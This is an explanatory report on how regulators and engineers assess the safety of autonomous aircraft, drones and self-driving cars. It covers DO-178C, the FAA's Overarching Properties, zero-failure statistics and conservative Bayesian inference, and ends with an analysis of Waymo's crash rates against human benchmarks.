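For software and electronics, engineers express the continuum as a design assurance level (DAL). The levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where a failure could be catastrophic. The level depends on what the system is for. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a neural network that reads the signs beside a runway. If it only shows the signs to pilots as an aid, it can have level D, and a more critical version can have level C. If it sends its output to a system that steers the aircraft by itself, it needs level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

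The levels also limit what a maker gains from runtime assurance. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), current development processes require at least level C for a learned function, even when a level A monitor checks it. Adding a monitor therefore reduces the evidence a maker needs for the learned function but does not eliminate it.

### The trouble with DO-178C

DO-178C is the usual means of compliance for aircraft software. It has 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. Engineers derive high-level requirements for the software from what the aircraft system must do, and from those they derive low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They then trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

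They also derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also produce each outcome of every decision, and at level A they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the program brakes if an obstacle is ahead and the aircraft is moving. A level A test set needs three cases: both conditions true, only the obstacle present, and only the aircraft moving. If the tests leave some code unused, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

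This is a sensible way to find mistakes in hand-written code, although nobody can convert it into a failure rate, as Rushby's conundrum about the 45 extra objectives showed. For a neural network, the developers can produce much of the same paperwork without learning anything useful. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a few images will exercise nearly all of it. The network's behaviour comes from the numbers that training produced, which the coverage measurement does not include.

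Tracing each requirement to the part of the system that implements it also fails for neural networks. One small network that reads a runway from camera images takes in 128 pixels and passes them through layers of 16, 8 and 8 artificial neurons to two outputs. It has only 2,290 adjustable numbers, very few by current standards, but no engineer can point to the ones that implement a requirement about shadows.

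### Three properties instead of 71 objectives

In 2016 the FAA began looking for a shorter list of things to prove, which it named the Overarching Properties. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the three that remained by 2019. The delivery vehicle can illustrate them:

- **Intent:** the functions that the developers defined are correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system. The vehicle whose requirements omitted mobility scooters lacks this property.
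- **Correctness:** the system does what the developers defined, in the conditions they can foresee. A vehicle that should stop for children, but misses them in low sun, lacks this one.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the defined functions do not need has no unacceptable effect on safety. A forgotten test mode that releases the brakes would violate this.

A product with all three properties should be fit for certification, however its developers made it. This approach is much less prescriptive than DO-178C, and to show intent, someone must argue that the requirements are right. But the properties include no numbers or tests. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* considers them too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance without refinement.

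Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried to do so for neural networks in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. They work for GE's aerospace and energy companies, and the FAA sponsored the study, though its findings are not FAA policy. The team had already applied the properties to a level D system, and this study uses a hypothetical level A system.

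### Keeping an aircraft on the centre line

The system steers an aircraft along the runway's centre line after touchdown, for example when the pilot has lost consciousness. Cameras on the nose and both wings film the runway. Each camera has its own input filter, which rejects images unlike the training data, and its own neural network, which calculates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three sets of results and sends steering instructions to the autopilot.

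The team began with the hazards. Losing the steering and steering wrongly are both catastrophic, which makes it hard to err on the side of caution. A stricter input filter prevents some wrong answers by letting fewer strange images through. But if fog makes all three filters reject their images, the autopilot has no answer, which is also catastrophic.

Paul and colleagues then set out an argument for each property, in which a claim rests on premises that must be supported with evidence. For intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data must suit the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. For correctness, the developers must train the network properly and then check it on separate data, first after training and then on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. The data must be separate because developers who have seen the final test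 images may tune the network to pass them.

Innocuity was the difficult property to show, because engineers cannot identify unneeded parts of a neural network as they can find unneeded code in an ordinary program. Paul and colleagues instead require the developers to identify every way in which the network could contribute to an accident, and to guard against each one either in the network's requirements or elsewhere in the aircraft. They count a wrong answer to an ordinary image as one of these ways, even though networks normally give some wrong answers. If the developers identify every dangerous behaviour and guard against it, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

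The conclusion follows only if the list is complete, which the team admits in a footnote is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world. Under this argument, engineers search for unforeseen failures instead of unneeded parts. Neither search has a natural end, but the search for failures is probably better because engineers at least know how to begin it.

The safeguards are weak. If all three sets of answers disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce a failure. This rule does not help when two networks make the same mistake, which is quite likely if they learned from the same images. It is also unclear what an announcement achieves in the version without a human supervisor. The team calls this use of redundancy a simple notional example, and a real design would need a backup way of steering.

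The requirements have a similar gap. One requires the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the centre line, but none of those the team sets out gives a tolerance, so a network that was wrong by ten degrees would still comply. The low-level requirement is that the training data include every known natural variation that could affect the output. This prescribes part of how developers make the network, although the team set out to judge the product.

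The evidence came from a public collection of simulator images. A simulated Cessna moved along one runway while a camera on its right wing took a picture every second. Each picture was shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network small enough for a verification tool. The network was trained on 179,327 images and tested on 26,396. The average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. These figures combine the errors in position and angle, so they do not measure how many metres the aircraft would be from the centre line.

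Results from one simulated runway could not support approval at level A, even if the errors were tiny. Paul and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they offer the premises as a template for other engineers to fill with evidence. The questions they leave open include how to tell whether a set of images represents real conditions, how to define an abnormal image, and how to estimate a network's failure probability as engineers do for ordinary sensors. Without that probability, nobody can check whether the system meets the limit on catastrophic failures.

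They also expect each maker to write a plan as detailed as one for DO-178C. Like section 23.2310, the three properties are short, and most of the work is again in the means of compliance.

### What the newest rules fix

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, also writes some rules as required results, such as the special condition for vertical take-off aircraft that Cook and colleagues cite. For learned components, EASA's guidance centres on "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on data, training and testing that should find and correct errors in what a network learns. Learning assurance specifies the development process more than the result, since the developer still has to propose how accurate the network needs to be for its particular use. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07).

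In August 2025, the US FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. It would replace case-by-case waivers, a change that CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* regards as a possible turning point for deliveries and inspections. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that on 3 December the rule was still under review at the White House, where it had been since July.

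The US Department of Transportation describes the proposal as "performance-based". The summary in FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* suggests a mixture:

| What the proposal fixes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Results | Detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position; do not interfere with traffic at airports |
| Designs and operating limits | Weigh no more than 1,320 pounds; fly no higher than 400 feet; carry lights and broadcast an identity signal; stay away from large open-air crowds |
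| Processes | Identify hazards, train staff, protect computers from attack and keep records |

The drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Their makers would test them against industry standards, so much of the detail would again appear in the means of compliance. The proposal also follows the safety continuum. An operator with a small fleet of light drones would need only a permit, while one with bigger, faster or more numerous drones would need a certificate and a formal system for managing safety. Flights over more densely populated areas would face tighter restrictions.

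The most disputed part of the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The drone could then rely on radio signals in more situations and would need its own sensors less. However, part of the burden of avoiding collisions would shift to pilots who may have no suitable equipment and may not see a small drone in time. The FAA reopened the question for comment in January 2026, according to its notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

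The FAA summary gives no limit on how many people the drones may injure. But operators would have to report every drone's flight hours and any flight that causes more than $500 in property damage. From those reports, the FAA could calculate the number of damaging flights per flight hour and, if it wished, set a threshold for that rate.

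## How much evidence an achieved safety record needs

A drone operator that reported no damaging flights to the FAA would have a reported rate of zero, whether it had flown for one afternoon or ten years. To tell the two cases apart, the FAA would have to work out how high the true rate could be in each case despite the clean record.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Solving e^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so

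*λ* ≤ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for kilometres or deliveries as well as for hours, which is why the delivery vehicle needs 300 million kilometres without a serious injury to show a rate of one per 100 million.

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one unit would take about 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand units would take 342 years. The limit is not absurdly strict, though. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many systems that could fail.

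The "95 per cent" means that an unacceptable system would rarely produce such a record. It is not the probability that this system is acceptable, which also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

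They then looked for ways round the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

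Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Even if the same program received only one input a minute and a test rig ran it a thousand times faster, Butler and Finelli calculate that finding the last bug that must be found would take 42 years. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing.

A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, run all three, and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. For a program that runs once a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which would make an ultra-reliable system out of ordinary parts. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence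 would predict.

Testing cannot justify the assumption of independence either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. A maker who multiplies the failure rates of a camera and a radar also assumes that they fail independently.

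Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, should give it a probability of

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Better statistics will not improve these odds much, they argue, because the shortage is of evidence.

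Regulators have responded in different ways. British nuclear guidelines at the time never allowed a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety software, so designers had to add other protection. The aviation standard that preceded DO-178C set no numerical limits for software errors because its drafters found no method of estimating them that they could trust at such low rates. It specified good practice instead, which is how Rushby's conundrum about the 45 extra objectives arose. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

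### Miles without a death

Human driving sets a less demanding limit. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, used the American figure for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

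A single death does not make the demonstration impossible, but it makes it longer. If *m* is the number of deaths expected at the limit, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). This falls to 5 per cent when *m* is 4.74, so the company needs 435 million miles. Comparing two rates is much harder than staying under a fixed limit:

| What the company wants to show | Miles |
|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after no deaths | 275 million |
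| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| The same, after two deaths | 578 million |
| The cars' own death rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion |
| Better than human drivers, if the cars are 20 per cent better | 11 billion |
| Better than human drivers, if the cars are 5 per cent better | 215 billion |

The last two rows give the company an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Kalra and Paddock obtain them from

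*n* = *λ*₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*λ*₀ − *λ*₁))²,

where *λ*₀ is the human rate and *λ*₁ is the car's. The 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence and the 0.842 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. The gap between the rates is squared, so a small improvement takes far more driving to confirm than a large one. Over 11 billion miles the better cars would kill about 99 people, and human drivers would kill about 124.

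The figure of 275 million miles also understates how much driving is likely to be needed, because most cars that are safer than human drivers would fail the test. A car 20 per cent safer has only a 9 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. To have an 80 per cent chance, a car must be about 13 times as safe as human drivers.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises calculations by RAND, Volvo and Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism of RAND is partly fair. RAND's figure of 275 million miles does not use that distribution, and its figure of 11 billion miles involves about 99 expected deaths, enough for the distribution to be accurate enough. But for a car 80 per cent better than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low, because Kalra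 and Paddock's own zero-failure calculation requires 275 million even for a car that killed nobody.

### What evidence about the design adds

All of these figures treat the system as a sealed box. A maker usually knows something about what is inside, and Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides from 2018, explains how to count that knowledge. Scrutiny of the requirements, the design and the code gives people some confidence that the software has no dangerous fault at all. Let *P* be the probability that it has none, and let *p* be the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have one. A demand is an occasion on which the software has to work, such as an hour of flight. The probability of surviving *n* demands is

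*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Software without a fault handles any number of demands without failing, so the first term does not shrink as *n* grows. The second term, which covers faulty software that happens not to fail, shrinks towards zero.

Take *P* = 0.9, *p* = 10⁻⁴ and *n* = 10,000. Faulty software would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so the total probability of survival is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 0.937. If the software survives, the probability that it has no fault rises only from 0.9 to 0.9/0.937, or about 0.96, so most of the confidence was there before the test began.

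Nobody knows *p*, but the calculation can do without it. If *p* were large, the fault would probably have shown itself already, and if it were tiny, the fault would seldom matter in future. The worst value lies in between. (For predicting the next 10,000 demands, it is about 7 in 100,000.) Rushby cites a theory by statisticians at City University in London, including Littlewood and Strigini, that finds the worst case and so gives a guaranteed minimum. After 10,000 clean demands, the chances of future survival are:

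| Further demands | With no prior opinion | With *P* = 0.9 and the worst *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 97% |
| 90,000 | 10% | 93% |
| Any number | 0% | 90% |

In Rushby's example, all the aircraft of one type fly about a billion hours over their lifetime, and the maker can test for perhaps 100,000. With a *P* of 0.9, he would expect one in ten aircraft types to have a fault, so the second term matters too. That term stays large enough to be useful if the hours already flown without failure are at least a tenth of the total to be predicted, which would seem to require 100 million hours of testing.

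Rushby's solution is to predict in stages. A new type enters service with few aircraft, so the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months. If they pass without a failure, those hours support a prediction for the next six months, when there are more aircraft, and the regulator can ground the fleet if something goes wrong. Passengers bear the remaining risk. The probability of a failure during a tenfold growth in experience is at most 7 per cent with *P* = 0.9 and 0.7 per cent with *P* = 0.99.

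This suggests an answer to Rushby's conundrum. The extra objectives for critical software need not reduce a failure rate step by step if they make it more likely that the software has no fault. The idea remains in use in the Assurance 2.0 method, which, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), includes a theory linking the probability of having no fault to reliability. But Rushby's 0.9 is an illustration, and meeting 71 objectives does not by itself establish the value of *P*.

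For a neural network such as the delivery vehicle's detector, *P* is close to zero, because the network certainly mislabels some images. A monitor can supply the missing confidence because it is simple and has written requirements. The pair's rate of dangerous failure is at most the controller's rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor has a fault. If the controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor has a fault, the rate for the pair is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. Rushby's slides instead multiply the controller's reliability by the monitor's probability of having no fault, which would make the pair worse than either. The rate for the pair is an average that reflects uncertainty about whether the monitor has a fault. If it does have one, the vehicle may be a hundred times as dangerous as the average suggests.

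### Conservative inference for autonomous vehicles

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adapted the City University theory to road vehicles. Earlier versions dealt only with systems that had never failed, so they did not suit cars, which sometimes crash.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics updates a prior belief with data, and that prior must give a probability for every possible failure rate. People often choose a mathematically convenient curve, which implies knowledge they do not have. This does little harm when there is plenty of data, but when there have been no failures, or almost none, the choice of curve can determine the answer.

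Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less:

- a goal *ε* that the engineers were aiming for, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers;
- a probability *θ*, before road testing, that the car meets this goal;
- a floor below which no car's rate can go, because tyres burst and engines fail even when the software is perfect (10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, for instance).

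Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence that the true rate is below the required limit *L*. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior always has a simple form, with probability *θ* on a single rate at or below the goal and the remainder on a single rate above it. If nobody has died in *n* miles, the two rates are *ε* and a rate barely above *L*, and the guaranteed confidence is

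*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ].

With Kalra and Paddock's human death rate as the limit and a goal a hundred times lower, 95 per cent confidence requires:

| Prior confidence *θ* that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 50 per cent sure needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, and a more doubtful one needs more. Good evidence about the design can reduce the miles needed to a quarter. The danger, shown in the last row, is that an assessor who starts out 95 per cent sure needs no driving at all, so the safety judgement rests entirely on how they became so sure.

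With *θ* at 90 per cent and the floor at 10⁻¹⁵, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, more than three times the 435 million required by the method without a prior. The assessor's belief allows for a car so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, so under the worst prior a death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. An assessor who could justify a more detailed belief would need fewer miles. Relying on design evidence therefore saves a maker many miles while the record is clean, but after the first fatal crash it may add more miles than it saved. That seems reasonable when the maker's strong claim has turned out badly.

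Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

### Assumptions behind the count

These calculations treat every mile as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. Zhao and colleagues regard this as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but it can fail when a vehicle drives the same roads repeatedly. Suppose the delivery vehicle collects its 300 million kilometres by driving the same 3,000 kilometres of suburban streets 100,000 times. If the danger comes mostly from street layout, such as hidden driveways, the record provides far less evidence about the next suburb than 300 million kilometres of different streets would. Statisticians have begun to relax the assumption that trials are separate, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites recent work on tests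 that may be correlated.

The software also has to stay the same, and makers usually update it while they are testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it may be. A strict inspector would therefore start the count again after each update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple safety subsystem without learned parts prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the neural network changes. They call this a first approximation, because a new network may make mistakes that the subsystem does not catch. For larger changes, they extend their method to two rates, one before the change and one after, and the assessor states what is known about how they are related.

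They use the same extension when a car moves to a different environment. Littlewood and Strigini are less hopeful about such moves for software in general, because nobody knows how to measure the "stress" that an environment places on a program. An engineer can say that a bridge carries twice the load it was tested with, but there is no comparable figure for how much more stress a suburb places on the car's software once residents start to park on the street.

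The hardest assumption to defend is the prior. One source for it is the maker's history. If a development method has succeeded in all of *k* earlier projects, and nobody had an opinion about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). That chance is 90 per cent after eight straight successes and 95 per cent after eighteen. Success means that the earlier product reached its target, which can be known only after a very long time in service. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Zhao and colleagues would use the same kind of history, discounted to be cautious, together with verification and simulation. Their case is much better for a monitor that does little more than stop the car than for a network that recognises pedestrians.

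### Milder accidents and near-misses

Milder accidents are more common than deaths, so their rates take less driving to establish. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a car causes no more reported injuries than human drivers do, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would show the same for crashes. Records from driverless fleets now allow such comparisons. Drawing a conclusion about deaths from them requires assuming that milder accidents and deaths occur in the same proportions as they do with human drivers, who have about 174 reported crashes for every death. An automated car might have half as many crashes as human drivers over the same distance because it never bumps into anything while parking, but fail to detect lorries crossing a fast road. If its crashes were three times as likely to be fatal, it would kill 50 per cent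 more people than human drivers do.

Comparing a fleet's safety record with that of human drivers also requires counting crashes and injuries the same way for both. According to a study that Kalra and Paddock cite, people fail to report about a quarter of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes, so a fleet that reports every crash and injury, however minor, will look less safe than it is by comparison.

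Near-misses are more frequent still. Suppose that the delivery vehicle makes an emergency stop near a pedestrian once in every 10,000 kilometres. Its injury rate is the rate of such stops multiplied by the chance that one ends in an injury, plus the rate of injuries that happen without a stop. To stay within one serious injury per 100 million kilometres, no more than one stop in 10,000 may end in a serious injury. By the rule of three, showing this directly takes 30,000 stops without such an injury, or 300 million kilometres of driving, which is the same distance needed to show the injury rate without counting near-misses. Near-misses help only if the maker can estimate the chance of injury in some other way, for instance by staging thousands of emergency stops with dummies on a test track. Even then, the count omits every pedestrian the vehicle failed to detect, because it did not brake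 for them.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of public-road tests by Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, and fitted trends to the number of times test drivers took over from the car. They recommended using such trends to plan tests, but in the later paper Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on them. Littlewood and Strigini's account of debugging suggests one reason for caution. Engineers remove the frequent faults first, so takeovers can become much rarer while a fault that will kill somebody remains. Takeovers also become rarer if drivers come to trust the car more.

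### Simulation

Simulated driving costs little, and by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with about 20 million driven on public roads. If 10 billion simulated miles passed without a death, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at 0.03 per 100 million miles, far below the rate for human drivers. That limit would apply to real roads only if the simulator reproduced what the sensors detect and how people respond to the car, and presented situations about as often as they occur on the road.

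The simulator would also have to contain the situations that lead to deaths. Suppose that the delivery vehicle meets something the simulator lacks, such as a mobility scooter, once every million kilometres, and that one in 50 of these meetings causes a serious injury. The vehicle would then seriously injure two people per 100 million kilometres, twice its limit, regardless of its results in the simulator. Errors in the simulated physics matter too, as Jäger and colleagues found when their pavement robot left its path using settings that had worked in simulation.

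Developers often choose scenarios for simulation because they are difficult, which is a good way to find faults. To turn a pass rate on these scenarios into an accident rate, however, they must weight each scenario by how often it occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a 2025 conference paper, identifies this gap.

### Models of how harm comes about

Another approach is to break an accident into its causes and measure each one separately. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses why safety arguments for learned systems are uncertain and looks for ways to extend conventional assurance. It claims only that the extensions, used together, may partly close the gap with conventional systems. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, from the University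 of York, proposes models that combine fixed rules, probabilities and causal links. It uses driving examples to show how engineers could trace hazards and derive safety requirements from such a model.

For the delivery vehicle, a small causal model might link three events. A child steps out close in front once in every 100,000 kilometres, the detector responds late 1 time in 1,000, and a late response causes a serious injury 1 time in 5. Multiplying these invented figures gives one serious injury per 500 million kilometres, well within the limit. The maker could estimate the first figure from about 10 million kilometres of driving, the second from recorded images and the third from braking tests.

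The multiplication assumes the detector is no more likely to be late when a child steps out than at any other time. Suppose it is late only in low sun, which is present for 5 per cent of the driving, and that it is late 1 time in 50 then. The average is still 1 in 1,000. But if half the children step out in low sun, because school ends late on winter afternoons, the detector is late for 1 child in 100. The injury rate becomes one per 50 million kilometres, twice the limit. A causal model with sunlight as a common cause of both events would show this, and the maker could check it without waiting for an injury.

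Engineers can also use such a model to express how confident they are. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds one from fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into larger ones. It adds factors such as the training data's suitability, the trained model's robustness and test coverage. Someone still has to supply the probabilities that connect good test coverage to safe behaviour.

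Butler and Finelli's objection to voting software applies to all these models. An engineer can include a common cause only after thinking of it, and if the model omits one, the events linked by that cause will look independent in any test of practical length. A causal model is therefore most useful for finding out which conditions to measure next, and least useful for proving that a very low injury rate is correct.

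## Self-driving cars judged by their safety record

Waymo's driverless taxis are the fullest test so far of judging an autonomous system by its results. According to Waymo's safety page, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of June 2026, up from 170.7 million six months earlier, when the total covered one fewer city. Kalra and Paddock would require 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's total is almost that large. It is more than enough for judging injuries.

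### Crashes per million miles

Waymo counts its driverless cars' crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault. It then estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
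| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts, and a count that small is sensitive to chance. Applying the method Waymo uses for the error bars on its crash rates to a count of three gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. The figure for all reported injuries is based on about 182 crashes, compared with an expected 1,023, and the same method gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent. Both calculations treat the human benchmark as exact.

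The gains vary widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 7 with pedestrians against 93, 9 with cyclists against 65, and 2 single-vehicle crashes against 72. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169, and these make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo had 9 against 13, too small a difference to rule out chance.

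*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, made the same comparison after 56.7 million miles and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. The newer figures use the same methods, but Waymo publishes them on its own website.

### Choosing the human drivers

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total mileage for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would mislead in both cities.

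The researchers assume that human drivers fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and they raise the injury benchmark to account for this. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. They don't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

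Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead if the rates count different things. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's crashes are almost always with cars outside the fleet, so its rate corresponds to the second figure. Comparing it with the first figure for human drivers would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both its fleet and human drivers.

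Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. A driverless car also often has nobody inside to injure, but this cannot explain much of the difference, because airbags open in an empty Waymo too, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

### Checks from outside the company

In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that no one could yet call robotaxis safer, and that there were better ways to prevent fatal crashes in any case. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* put Waymos' serious-injury rate at about a tenth of human drivers'. But it conceded that outsiders ought to be doing analyses that only Waymo's researchers had done.

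The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has since done some of that work. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS judged which of 736 crash reports from several companies described crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. It kept 22 per cent, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles. On that count, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

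Sorting the crashes required judgement. For example, if somebody complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers assumed that the police would not have heard about it. But they would have had to wrongly discard more than 130 driverless Waymo crashes to eliminate Waymo's advantage. The results varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

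IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage and so covers every company. Its results agree with Waymo's on junctions and single-vehicle crashes, but they cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

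Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined the causes of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, using Waymo's accounts of them. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo that struck a person or vehicle and may have been at fault. That Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The accounts are Waymo's own, but they fit the pattern of crash types in its statistics.

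For injuries, then, the evidence now favours The Argument over Zipper, at least for one company on city streets.

### Deaths

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, they would have a one-in-five chance of causing at most one death over the same distance. City streets may also have a different death rate from the national average. Waymo agrees that its mileage is too low to compare death rates, and it includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries.

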